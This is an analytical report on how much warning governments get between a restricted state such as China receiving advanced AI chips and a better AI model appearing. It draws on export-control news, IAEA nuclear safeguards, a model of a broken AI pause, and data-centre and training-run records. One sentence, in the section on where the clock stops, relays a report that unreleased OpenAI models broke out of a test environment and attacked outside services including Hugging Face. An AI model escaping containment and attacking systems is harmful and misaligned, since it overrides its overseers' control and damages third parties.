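# Warning time between the arrival of AI chips in a restricted state and a visible jump in AI capability

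## What warning time means and how to calculate it

Warning time is the interval between the day outside observers recognise that a country has obtained a large number of advanced AI chips and the day a better AI model made with those chips comes out. AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips, especially those of the American company Nvidia. Since 2022 the United States has limited the sale of these chips to China through export controls, which forbid companies to sell listed goods to certain foreign buyers or require them to get a licence first. China is therefore a restricted state, one whose access to advanced AI chips depends on other countries' export controls. A compute influx is a large, rapid increase in the chips available to developers in such a state, whether through purchase, smuggling, release from storage or rental abroad.

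Suppose that 100,000 advanced chips enter a restricted state today. That number is realistic. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US licenses allow up to 100,000 chips for each approved Chinese company, though most of the chips must stay outside the mainland. (The H200 is an Nvidia processor two generations behind the company's newest.) Warning time depends on when outsiders learn of the chips and when a better model appears, both measured in months from the chips' arrival. A government that learns of the chips in March and sees the model in December has about nine months to act, but it has no time if it learns of both on the same day.

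### From licence to measured model

Nine events occur between the paperwork and the better model. The table counts months from the chips' arrival, which is month 0. The months are round numbers for the arithmetic further on, not estimates.

| Event | What happens | Month in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or order | A government permits the sale, or the buyer places the order | −5 |
| Shipment | The seller hands the chips to a carrier | −1 |
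| Arrival | The chips enter the territory where developers will use them | 0 |
| Power-on | The chips run in a data centre, with electricity, cooling and networking | 2 |
| Start of training | A developer begins a training run on them | 3 |
| End of training | The run finishes | 6 |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff put the model to work | 7 |
| Release | Outsiders can use the model | 9 |
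| Independent measurement | Someone other than the developer publishes test results | 10 |

Only the last event shows whether the model is a capability jump, meaning that its measured performance rose more than the existing trend and measurement error would explain.

Months can pass between a change in export rules and the arrival of chips. The US Department of Commerce published its rule for case-by-case review of H200 exports on 15 January 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Six months later, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still described deliveries as negligible, although more buyers had been licensed. The first sizeable arrivals were reported on 19 August, when Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) carried a Reuters report that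 ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, had each received about 10,000 chips in recent weeks. An observer who measured warning time from the January rule would have expected a new model about half a year too early.

A sale does not guarantee an arrival either, because Beijing also has to approve imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, and Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the city cannot power them. Those chips do not count as arrived under the table's definition. Rented chips, however, can arrive without crossing the restricted state's border. According to the American think tank IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia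 chips in Thailand. In a case like that, warning time starts when the chips reach Thailand.

### What the chips do after power-on

How soon AI chips produce results depends on what developers use them for. In pre-training, a developer builds a new base model by training it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data, which occupies many chips for weeks or months. Post-training trains an existing base model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever succeeded. This can take far less time. Inference means running a finished model to answer its users. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that serving customers and doing research require the same chips, so chips used for one are unavailable for the other.

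A single influx of chips can therefore lead to a new model within weeks, within a year or not at all. If the developer already has a good base model that needs more post-training, that work can start almost as soon as the chips arrive. If the developer uses the chips for inference, customers get faster answers, but perhaps no new model follows. Even then, the new chips may help indirectly by freeing older ones for training. CNA relays a report that Chinese officials wanted companies to use their limited H200 purchases for training and to prioritise Chinese processors for inference, which would make the shorter times more likely.

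The number of chips also affects timing. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The length of a training run is its total FLOP divided by the FLOP per second that the chips actually deliver. Because chip models differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing performance. Doubling the H100-equivalents halves the length of a given run if the software keeps the chips equally busy, though developers may prefer to train a bigger model in the same time.

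### Conversion time, detection lag and warning time

Conversion time, C, runs from arrival to the first release of a model that the new chips made possible. Detection lag, D, runs from arrival to the day an observer has evidence of the influx and reads it correctly; it is negative if the evidence comes before the chips do. Warning time is the difference:

W = C − D

In the example, the model comes out in month 9. If an observer recognises the influx in month 4, W is five months. If recognition comes in month 11, W is minus two months, because the capability was visible before anyone recognised the influx. This kind of delay can happen when the evidence is in the model itself. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had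 trained them on Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips. Nobody could run that test before the weights were public.

The term "conversion time" comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it as the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb, and estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The agency excludes transport to the conversion plant, assembly of the device, and everything later. It also assumes that the plants exist and that the state has tested its processes, which shortens the estimate. The definition of C for chips is less strict, since it includes installation. A state with an empty data hall already connected to power will have a shorter C than one that still has to build a hall.

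An earlier IAEA rule, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, was that detection time should roughly match conversion time. For chips, the same rule would make W about zero. A nuclear inspector who meets the rule still has the time it takes to assemble the device, but a released model has no assembly step to provide that extra time.

The labels "before", "during" and "after" describe when an observer recognises the influx. "Before" means before training starts, which in the example is any day up to month 3. "During" means from the start of training until the model is first used. It includes the short gap after training ends because nobody has the benefit of the model yet. "After" means once the model is in use or released, which in the example is from month 7. W can still be positive when recognition comes "after". An observer who recognises the influx in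 month 8 is late, since the developer's staff have had the model for a month, but W is still plus one.

A positive W is useful only if it exceeds the response time, which is how long a government needs to decide on an answer and carry it out. Five months of warning is not enough for a measure that takes eight. Gan gives the same condition for a case in which two rival powers agree to pause AI development and one secretly breaks the agreement. Detection delay plus implementation delay must be less than the time the cheating side needs to catch up, provided that the time left in the pause is longer than the catch-up time. Subtracting the detection delay from both sides shows that W must exceed the response time, where W is calculated with catch-up time in place of C. Governments can take weeks to act even when the decision is easy. Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell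 H200s to approved Chinese customers, but the rule did not appear until mid-January.

### The lag built into periodic figures

Much of what outsiders know about chips comes from figures that appear monthly or quarterly, and these carry a delay that simple arithmetic gives. Call the length of the reporting period P and the publication lag L, the time from the end of the period to the day the figures come out. A chip that arrives t days into the period waits P − t days for the period to end, then L days for publication:

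lag = P − t + L

The lag is L for a chip that arrives on the last day (t = P) and L + P for one that arrives on the first day (t = 0). If a chip is equally likely to arrive on any day, t averages P/2 and the average lag is L + P/2.

In a monthly series with a reporting period (P) of 30 days and a publication lag (L) of 20 days, a chip first appears between 20 and 50 days after arrival, or 35 days on average. In a quarterly series with P = 90 and L = 25, the range is 25 to 115 days and the average is 70. The 25-day lag is realistic, since Nvidia reported on 17 November on a quarter that ended on 25 October. Most of the quarterly delay comes from the length of the period. Halving L would shorten the average delay by about 12 days, while switching to monthly figures with the same L would shorten it by 30.

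One high figure can be noise, so a cautious analyst may wait for a second. Each further figure adds one reporting period, P, to the delay. With a second figure, the average delay rises to 65 days for the monthly series and 160 days for the quarterly one. Waiting helps only if the chips keep arriving, because a single large consignment raises only one figure.

In the example, quarterly figures provide evidence an average of 70 days after the chips arrive, before training starts. In the worst case, the evidence comes after 115 days, during training. An analyst who waits for the second quarterly figure has that evidence after a bit more than five months, when the run is nearly over and release is less than four months away.

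These calculations start from whatever event the data series records. Import statistics record entry into a customs territory, while a seller's accounts record sales. If chips cross the border 150 days after the sale, a quarterly account published 25 to 115 days after the sale arrives 35 to 125 days before the chips do, so D can be negative. This earlier warning is less certain, because the accounts don't show whether the chips will get through.

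### A published figure and a recognised influx

The formula gives the day on which somebody could know, but D continues until somebody does. Gan recounts that in a 1989 assessment of how to verify START, the US–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, the US government distinguished between collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. For chips, D includes both the collecting and the judging, and the response time covers the countermeasures. The time taken by judging is the hardest to quantify.

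Analysts can also have the evidence and still miss what it means. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, recall that before the Tet Offensive of 1968 American analysts had evidence of a Communist build-up but did not expect a major attack during the holiday. Their recent example is R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek's model, which surprised policymakers in Washington in 2025. Most AI researchers were not shocked, since papers, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress in real time. Policymakers missed it because they spoke too rarely with those researchers and because outside observers assumed that better hardware was always the answer. The case shows that months can pass between open evidence and official understanding, although it involved software that made up for scarce chips rather than a missed influx of chips.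 A formula built on P and L leaves out that delay.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The choice of starting event changes C and D a great deal and W not at all, so long as both use the same one. With recognition in month 4 and release in month 9, the example gives:

| Clock starts at | Months to release | Months to recognition | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Arrival | 9 | 4 | 5 |
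| Power-on | 7 | 2 | 5 |

W will be wrong if the time to release and the detection lag are counted from different events. This can happen because developers tend to report how long a run took after the machines were switched on, while customs data start at the border. If release comes nine months after arrival and detection four months after arrival, W is five months. Subtracting the same four-month lag from the seven months between power-on and release gives only three. Subtracting the nine-month lag between order and detection from the nine months between arrival and release gives zero. Arrival is the sensible common start because orders can lapse and outsiders seldom learn the day of power-on.

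The end event does change W. If the clock stops at internal use, in month 7, the same observer has three months of warning. That number is more accurate for some purposes, because a model can have effects before outsiders can buy it. IFP notes that in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Release has the practical advantage of a public date, which internal use mostly lacks, but a warning time measured to release is best read as an upper limit.

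### Who would use the warning

Export-control officials want warning earliest. They can refuse licences, pursue smugglers and close gaps in the rules, but these steps work on chips still to come. Officials cannot recall chips already in a foreign data centre, so the most useful D for them is negative. On 16 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres abroad, The Indian Express reported. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* adds that the rule limits chip sales to data centres that plan to offer such access. Nvidia confirmed a day later that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China.

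Intelligence agencies would both supply the warning and use it. IFP wants American agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and what they do with it, using satellite images, infrared sensing and supply-chain records alongside spies and intercepts. This knowledge would also help negotiators, who could hardly trust an AI agreement if the other side might have large undeclared data centres.

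People who defend computer networks can use a later warning, because their deadline is the model's deployment. IFP estimated that by the end of 2026 Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which marked a jump in cyber capability. It estimated that this left the United States around four months to prepare. For that period it proposed, among other things, giving maintainers of critical systems AI tools to find and repair flaws in open-source software before attackers exploit them. The full version of the repair programme would take three years.

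## Theory: how early detection must come to be useful

Decades before anyone counted AI chips, nuclear inspectors had to decide how early detection must come to be useful. The IAEA checks that states with civilian nuclear programmes do not divert material from peaceful use to make weapons. Its inspectors cannot weigh every kilogram every day, so the agency used its estimates of conversion time to set how often they should check.

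### Deadlines for nuclear material

The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives a conversion time for each kind of material and a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion. A state can use plutonium or highly enriched uranium directly in a weapon, but it must first enrich low-enriched uranium further, which gives inspectors more time.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
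|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same elements in unirradiated compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same elements in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Suppose a state removes material the day after an inspection. Inspectors can first notice the loss at the next inspection, so it can stay hidden for at most the interval between inspections. If that interval is no longer than the conversion time, inspectors discover the loss by the time the bomb parts are ready. They cannot rule out that everything else, including the non-nuclear components, is already prepared, so the deadline for detection is the time the fastest plausible route would take.

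The agency's goals follow this reasoning only loosely. A state with plutonium metal could finish about three weeks before the one-month deadline. A state with low-enriched uranium that needed only three months would finish nine months before the one-year deadline.

The goals also depend on the significant quantity, which the agency defines as roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The deadlines in the table are for abrupt diversion, in which a state takes at least that much in a short time. To catch a state that removes a little at a time, inspectors compare the recorded stock with the actual stock over a longer accounting period.

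In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA kept the conversion times but redefined detection time as the time available to detect a step on the path to a weapon, for instance from the diversion of material to the end of that path. It also now plans inspections for each country, taking account of its nuclear industry and technical abilities. The time inspectors have therefore depends on both the material and what the country can do with it.

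### A secret advance during a pause

Gan asks the same question about two powers that have agreed to pause AI development. The follower, six months behind, secretly resumes work. The leader restarts its own programme after a detection delay D and an implementation delay ℓ. In a long enough pause, it keeps its lead only if

D + ℓ < T

where T is the follower's catch-up time, the months it needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. The follower's progress obeys this equation:

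dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0)

F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. Both are measured on a scale from 0 (an AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). The left-hand side is the follower's speed.

The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research. It starts from a base speed, a_B, and grows at the rate γ as the follower installs more compute. The factor φ(F_B)/φ(0) is there because better models help build better models, and it rises tenfold as F_B goes from 0 to 1. The part after the plus sign is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap. Gan's calibration puts δ at 10.6%.

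Diffusion is strong while the gap is wide and fades as it closes, which leaves the last stretch to the follower's own research. This is why a follower six months behind needs more than six months to catch a leader that has stopped. With a constant own-research speed a and a starting gap G, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, with u = δG/a

The ratio u compares diffusion with own research at the start. When diffusion is about four times as large as own research, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead.

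### Why the time shrinks while the gap stays the same

Gan calculates the catch-up time for different dates on which the follower might start cheating. The right-hand column is for a follower that is also six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from the leader.

| Month of the pause in which cheating starts | Catch-up time, main example (months) | Catch-up time, equal compute (months) |
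|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 2.37 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.22 |

The pause stops research on better AI models, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every twelve months. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 has the same AI model and the same gap to close as on the first day of the pause, but twice the research capacity.

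Catch-up time in the main example falls by less than half over that year because diffusion does not depend on the follower's compute. It falls further for a follower that relies on its own research, reaching 28% of its starting value after 24 months, compared with 48% in the main example.

A detection standard that works at the start of a pause can therefore fail later. In Gan's illustration, the cheating begins in month 12 and the leader discovers it ten months later. That meets the one-year standard that was adequate on the first day of the pause, but the follower overtakes the leader about six weeks before the discovery.

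These numbers are illustrative calibrations based on a scenario, not estimates of how far China is behind the United States or how fast it could catch up. Gan took the starting value of 12 months and the six-month lag from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios and forecasts, and then chose a_B and δ to reproduce both. The calibration initially puts the share of progress that comes from diffusion at 81%, but nobody has measured that share.

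The direction of the result is much more certain than the number of months. Gan proves that catch-up time must fall whenever both capability levels stay fixed and the follower's research capacity grows. The size of the fall depends on the inputs, and far more on the rate of compute growth than on the length of the scenario. Stretching the whole scenario from 18 months of full-speed progress to 36 changes the month-24 figure only from 5.74 to 5.80.

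### Deterring a rival and having time to respond

Gan treats detection as a matter of chance. If monitoring produces m findings a month on average, the probability of at least one finding within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

With the payoffs Gan assumes, deterrence needs little monitoring. A 32% chance of detection at the start of the pause is enough to make cheating unattractive, even though the average wait for a finding is then about 31 months.

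A government that wants time to respond needs much better odds. To limit its chance of missing the advance to 10%, it needs an average wait for a finding of no more than w/ln(10) for a window of length w. The limit is about five months for a 12-month window and less than two for a 4.4-month window. A licensed chip purchase breaks no agreement, so there is no cheating for monitoring to deter, and it is useful only if it leaves time to respond.

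### From a broken pause to a delivery of chips

Gan's model does not apply directly to a chip influx, because in its main case the leader has stopped, whereas American developers keep working when China obtains chips. Gan also shows that a follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. Catch-up time could then be infinite, yet the new chips could still produce a model that is dangerous in its own right, for example because it can break into computer networks. The deadline is therefore the arrival of the new model, whether or not it matches the best American one. Conversion time replaces catch-up time, as in the definition of warning time.

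Overtaking is an imperfect measure even for a pause. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and reaches the top of the scale first. Cheating succeeds in the model only because Gan assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

A purchase also increases compute suddenly, whereas Gan assumes it grows smoothly. The formula for a follower without diffusion gives a rough estimate of the effect. Against a leader that has stopped, a follower six months behind needs 8.0 months to catch up if it has a quarter of the leader's compute, 6.0 if it has half and 4.4 if it has the same amount. A purchase that quadruples the follower's compute from a quarter to parity would immediately cut the time available by 3.6 months. The calculation starts when the chips are running, so it excludes installation time.

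Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a hypothetical case closer to a purchase. A treaty limits the compute used to train any one model. A country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre, and a member may want to leave the treaty to stay ahead. Like the IAEA, Finke bases the deadline on the fastest known route, and recommends requiring four months' notice before a member leaves because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

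The recommendation allows little delay in detection. If a member discovers the project two months after construction starts and gives four months' notice, it is not free to act until month 6, when the data centre may already have been running for two months. The member would then have time to act only if the training run were long enough. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict such increases in compute, so a way to detect purchases in advance would change the calculation.

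### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Centrifuges and AI chips both have civilian uses, which makes it hard to tell what they are for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that the same types of centrifuge can produce uranium for reactors or for bombs, depending on how long they run and how operators arrange them. The purpose of AI chips is even harder to judge from outside, because a training run for a beneficial model and one for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. An observer who learns of a delivery therefore can't tell from that alone whether the chips will train a new model or serve customers.

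No agreed amount of compute corresponds to the 8 kg of plutonium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) acknowledges that training compute is only sometimes a proxy for risk. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) warns that dangerous capabilities may require less compute over time, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends updating any threshold as algorithms become more efficient. An analyst who sees chips arrive in batches therefore cannot say on which day there were enough to matter, whereas a nuclear inspector knows when 8 kg of plutonium are missing.

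Chips also differ from plutonium in that developers can reuse them for one training run after another. An observer who discovers an influx too late for the first model may still have warning of the second, so late detection is more useful than it would be with a bomb. But Shavit notes that people can copy a finished model's weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, so removing the chips afterwards would not remove the first model.

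The largest difference is that outsiders watching China's chip supply have no right to inspect data centres comparable to the IAEA's right to inspect nuclear sites. The IAEA starts with the conversion time and chooses how often to inspect. Outsiders cannot choose how often customs offices or companies publish figures, so they have to start with the delays in their evidence and ask whether conversion is slow enough for the evidence to arrive in time.

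Even inspection rights have not guaranteed detection. Baker recounts that an earlier IAEA system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Each of these programmes was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon, and governments strengthened the system after the Iraqi case.

### What timely detection means for AI

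Researchers on AI verification agree that speed matters, but they tie it to different events. Baker argues that states must catch violators "quickly and reliably", because weak monitoring tempts a state to cheat and makes it fear that others will cheat first. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, regard verification as a condition for "timely and effective enforcement". Neither source specifies a number of days. Shavit's proposed system would let inspectors determine from chip logs whether a forbidden training run took place in the past few months. That would be soon enough to punish a violation, but possibly too late to prevent the model from being trained.

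*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses the term breakout time for the interval between the start of an attempt to create a superintelligence and its success. Destroying chips would lengthen that interval if algorithms did not improve. The paper still favours tracking chips and checking their use, arguing that this is feasible and lets the world keep using the chips.

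Tracking chips could also give the earliest warning of an influx. Scher and Thiergart consider it more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and because developers may spread one training run over many sites. Following chips from the factory can produce evidence before they arrive, which searching for buildings cannot do. Searching also works only for large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is close to the size of the consignments ByteDance and Tencent each reportedly received in the summer of 2026, and either company could divide its chips among smaller sites.

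Short training runs are another difficulty. Baker and colleagues analyze only the use of thousands of chips for multiple months. A few weeks of post-training on an existing base model could fall outside that scope and still produce a better model.

The IAEA's practice of setting different deadlines for different starting materials therefore carries over well to chips. Chips that go into a powered data hall, at a company with a strong base model ready for post-training, are comparable to plutonium metal because little work remains, so warning has to come almost at once or before delivery. Chips in a warehouse without a power supply are more like low-enriched uranium. The number of chips may be the same in both cases, so an observer who knows only that number cannot tell which deadline applies.

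## Engineering records: from delivered chips to a released model

Engineering records show how far apart those two deadlines are. The American company xAI was running a training job 19 days after the first rack of chips entered its data centre in Memphis. A developer that still has to build a data centre typically needs one to two years before it can use its chips.

The table splits conversion time into stages. Only one of the first three rows applies to a given shipment of chips, depending on where it ends up. The fast and slow values come from records, forecasts and trends, but the typical values are partly judgement, especially for release, because developers seldom publish the date training ended.

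| Stage | Fast | Typical | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing chips in an empty hall with power | 19 days | 2–3 months | 5 months |
| Installing chips at a site that still needs a building or power | 4 months | 1–2 years | 2–3 years |
| Getting access to rented chips | Hours to days | 1 month | 4 months |
| Main training run | 2 months | 3–4 months | 7–9 months |
| End of the main run to public release | 6 weeks | 3 months | 7 months |

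### From the loading dock to the first training job

A delivered server needs a place in a rack, a power feed and cooling that can remove the heat of eight chips running at full power. Technicians then connect it to two networks, an ordinary one for data and commands and a much faster one that links the chips during training. Training spreads a single model over thousands of chips that have to exchange results at every step, so one bad cable can slow down all of them. Finally, engineers install the software and do a burn-in, which means running the machines at full load so that weak parts fail before an expensive training run depends on them.

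Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* is an American AI company's unusually frank account of this work. Its cluster had 4,088 H100s in 511 servers. About 10% of the servers did not start, mostly because of physical faults such as miswired cables and broken power supplies. In about a quarter, technicians had to reseat cables inside the casing. A design error split the fast network into eight unconnected networks, so the top layer needed rewiring. Then almost every port on the network switches overheated, because gaps in the racks let hot air flow back to the front. Many connections also turned out to be unreliable, but only once the chips began to use them.

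Faults continue after installation. Imbue's rule of thumb is that 3% of the machines in a new cluster break every week, and the company found it useful to have 10–20% more machines than a run needs. At Imbue's rates, a consignment of 10,000 H200s in 1,250 servers would include about 125 servers that do not start, and about 38 more would break each week. With enough technicians, the buyer can repair many servers at the same time, so a large consignment does not take proportionally longer than a small one.

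Training can start before all repairs are finished. Imbue ran jobs on 100 to 200 servers while the network was still unreliable, and it trained its 70-billion-parameter model within a few months. Installation and training therefore overlap somewhat, so adding the two stages slightly overstates conversion time.

The 19-day figure comes from xAI's Colossus, a much larger cluster. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, announced that the two companies had built the facility and its 100,000-chip computer in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. The 19 days are the relevant figure for conversion time because they start when the hardware arrives. But this is a supplier's claim about its own product, and the first training job may have used only some of the 100,000 chips.

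Even well-publicised construction times depend on when the count begins. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* claims that the company doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips in another 92 days, but it also gives 276 days from breaking ground to full scale, 62 days more than the two phases combined. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements, dates the first 100,000 chips to 2 September 2024 and the full 200,000 to 17 February 2025, 168 days later. An observer who relied on the 92-day figure would have expected the second half of the cluster about two and a half months too early.

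Experience with the hardware also affects the delay. According to Meta's *The Need for Speed* (2025), the time from a chip's general availability to its use in production at the company was 20 months for Nvidia's A100, four for the H100 and one for a chip of Meta's own. These periods include developing Meta's own servers, so they are much longer than the delay after a delivery. With the A100, training jobs often failed or stalled, and engineers had few software tools to find out why. The H200 is of the same generation as the H100 and the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, so Chinese developers can reuse much of their existing software.

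Nvidia's newer rack-scale systems put 72 chips into one liquid-cooled cabinet. Dell sells these systems and advertises racks that it has already assembled and tested, which would move some installation work from the data hall to the factory. TweakTown's *NVIDIA suppliers solve AI rack issues* reports that technical problems disrupted production from the end of 2024. Such problems lengthen the time between order and delivery, but not conversion time.

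xAI's second site provides dates for these systems. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, land clearing began at the end of February 2025, and satellite images and company statements indicate that about 110,000 chips were running by 19 October. A second batch of 110,000 followed by 6 April 2026 and another 220,000 by 15 June. The first phase thus took nearly eight months. *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories* gives a different number: it relays a company filing by SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, that puts the first cluster at 91 days. The company and Epoch AI presumably started counting from different events.

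### An empty hall, a site without power and a rented cluster

A buyer can install chips fastest in an empty hall that already has working power and cooling. In its satellite work, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between the completion of a data centre's roof and the start of operation, for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. Much of the fitting out is already complete in a powered hall, so installation there should take less than 150 days.

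A developer can also create such a hall by clearing out an old one. Converge Digest reports that Meta designed robots to move racks so that it could free enough power and cooling for 129,000 H100s.

Whether this is possible depends largely on how many chips arrive. Epoch AI lists more than 300 megawatts for the roughly 220,000 chips at the first Colossus site, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 10,000 H200s need about 14 megawatts, which ByteDance or Tencent could plausibly have available in data halls they already use. The 600,000 chips reportedly held in Hong Kong would need more than 800 megawatts, not far below Colossus 2's 946 megawatts.

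For a site without power, construction determines the schedule. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how far ahead a developer must plan at different levels of spending. Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. Colossus was a rare exception. It took 122 days, and xAI says others had told it to expect 24 months. At Colossus 2, the company saved time by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there.

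Conversion time starts when the chips arrive, so it excludes most of the half-year for buying them, which is largely negotiation and delivery. Epoch AI gives the example of a six-month lead time for Meta to expand a cluster by 10,000 A100s. Conversion time also excludes any construction done before the chips arrive. If a hall takes 18 months to build and the chips arrive in month 12, construction adds only six months.

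The reported shortage of electricity in Hong Kong therefore has little bearing on conversion time unless the chips are to run there. Once Beijing lets them into the mainland, the pace depends on the data centres that receive them, few of which could take a large share. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or some 78,000 H100-equivalents. Housing 600,000 H200s would take nearly eight sites with that computing capacity, but perhaps fewer with the same power supply as Horinger, because Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same work. The first chips could be in use within weeks and the last ones only after a year or more.

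Renting chips abroad avoids construction. Epoch AI found that Google Cloud accepts reservations with six hours' to three days' notice, and that cloud companies commonly rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months. That is enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same order of magnitude as the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model.

Large rentals take longer, but not by much if the chips are already running. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), the company signed agreements with the American developer Anthropic in May 2026, and capacity would grow over May and June. The announcement promised access to more than 300 megawatts of chips within the month. Google had to wait longer. According to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, Google signed on 5 June for about 110,000 chips from October and could withdraw if SpaceX failed to deliver them by the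 end of September.

For rented chips, conversion time has to be counted from the day the tenant gets access. If a data centre in Thailand has served other customers for a year before a Chinese company rents it, counting from the day the chips reached Thailand would make conversion time look a year longer than it was. The US interim rule of November 2026 is meant to close the rental route, which is the only one where installation time can be close to zero.

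### How long developers train

Epoch AI found that training runs for the largest language models released since 2020 lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). Its sample was 38 models, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Large runs such as the one for Meta's Llama 3 took up to 90 days in 2024. If the trend has held, runs for the largest models took six to seven months by late 2026. Smaller runs can be much shorter, such as DeepSeek-V3's, which took about two months.

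Epoch AI also argues that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense. Imagine a developer with a fixed budget who has to finish a model by a fixed date. Starting early leaves more time for training. Starting late means better chips for the same money and better algorithms. In the simplest version of the model, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T achieves

F = (T − S) · e^(gS)

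where g is the combined rate of progress in chips and algorithms. F is largest when the run lasts 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year and that algorithms become three times as efficient. This gives g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40 per year, and 1/g is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, actual runs would reach the limit in May 2027, though Epoch AI's range for that date spans four years.

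A developer in a hurry gives up little by stopping well short of the 8.6-month limit. In the same formula, a six-month run achieves 94% of the maximum and a three-month run 67%. The limit also depends heavily on the assumptions. An excerpt from Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*, the original analysis, puts it below three months if developers cannot upgrade their hardware during a run and below 1.2 years if they can.

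A developer in a restricted state has less reason to wait for better chips if it doubts it will be allowed to buy them next year. If it expects only algorithms to improve, 1/g rises to 10.9 months. It might still choose a short run, for example because domestic rivals received chips at the same time.

The main published objection is that developers do not make decisions this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* (2023) examined 95 training runs and found that the chips used were on average two and a half years old and cost roughly twice as much per unit of computation as the best available. New chips come out every one or two years, so delaying a run by a few months usually doesn't give developers better hardware. Developers can also keep using their chips after a run, so buying them shortly before the deadline is less wasteful than it is in the model. Members of EleutherAI,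 an open-source AI research group, said that progress was too unpredictable to plan around.

The objection convincingly explains how developers choose the length of a training run, but it does little to weaken the case for a limit. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which exceeds only the 5.4-month limit in the strictest version of the model. The critique's own rough estimate of the upper limit for runs before 2030 is also about six months. In a later reply, Epoch AI accepted that developers mainly weigh further improvement against the disadvantages of a late release, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold. Someone estimating conversion time can therefore use six to nine months as the slow value without settling the dispute.

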